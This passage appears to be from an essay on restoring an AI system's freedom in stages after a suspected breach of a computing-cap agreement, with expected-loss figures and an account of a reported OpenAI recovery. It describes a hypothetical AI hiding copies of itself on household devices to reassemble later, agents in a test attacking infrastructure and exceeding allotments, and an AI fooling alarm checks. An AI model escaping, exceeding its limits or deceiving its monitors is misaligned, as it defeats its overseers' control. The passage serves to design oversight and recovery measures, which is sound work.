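An investigation that finds nothing still leaves some chance that the AI breached the agreement. If the investigation would have found 90% of real breaches, that chance falls from 8.3% to about 0.9%. If a hostile AI would almost certainly escape once it had its freedom back, restoring all of that freedom at once has an expected loss of about 89, nearly as much as the 100 for a wrongful shutdown. A second independent check that finds nothing reduces this to about 9. These losses are upper limits, because the monitor would still be running, but they support restoring the AI's freedom in stages.

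Gruetzemacher suggests restarting systems in a "safe mode" for tests before they return to normal work. Under the computing cap, the AI could start with 1,000 chips and no outside connections, then regain the rest of its chips and finally its connections. Connections should come last because a hostile AI might have left something outside. Gruetzemacher imagines an AI that hides pieces of itself on household devices, with a program that monitors the news and reassembles it when people relax their restrictions. This is speculative, and an AI scattered this way would run very slowly, but looking for copies before reconnecting the AI takes comparatively little effort.

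OpenAI's recovery after July followed a similar order. OpenAI fairly quickly restored a limited way for models to run code, then reviewed each kind of work before letting it resume. It gave priority to moving safety and alignment work to the more secure environments. According to Campus Technology, OpenAI deactivated and encrypted the research model behind the attack. Other models could be used again without that one, and an agreement covering several AI systems could provide for the same.

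A restart should also remove what tempted the AI. For the computing cap, this might mean correcting an unrealistic workload that led the AI to exceed its allotment. In OpenAI's July test, 198 of the 898 tasks had never been solved by any OpenAI model, and OpenAI found that these accounted for 93% of the tasks the agents discussed on their message board. Repairing the network while giving the agents the same impossible tasks would have left them with the same motive. The instructions and controls in place at the restart also matter. When OpenAI later ran the test with those it uses for ChatGPT, its measure of the models' tendency to attack infrastructure fell by a factor of more than 100 in some cases.

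The operators can set the standard for a restart before any breach happens. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published in September 2026, argues that companies should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement-learning run. Ideally this would be a safety case, a full argument from evidence that the risk is acceptable, though OpenAI treats that as an aspiration for now. An agreement could require a short version that explains what caused the breach, how it was repaired and which tests the repair has passed. The AI would then know in advance what it had to help the operators demonstrate.

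The last question is how long an alarm should count against the AI. The operators can guard against salami tactics and a build-up of false alarms by keeping confirmed breaches on the record for years and deleting alarms they have shown to be false. If checks clear 90% of the false alarms, a compliant AI's chance of a mistaken shutdown within five years falls from the earlier 11% to about 1 in 25,000. An AI that exceeds its cap every month gains nothing from this rule unless it can fool the checks, so the people who clear alarms need evidence that the AI can't alter.
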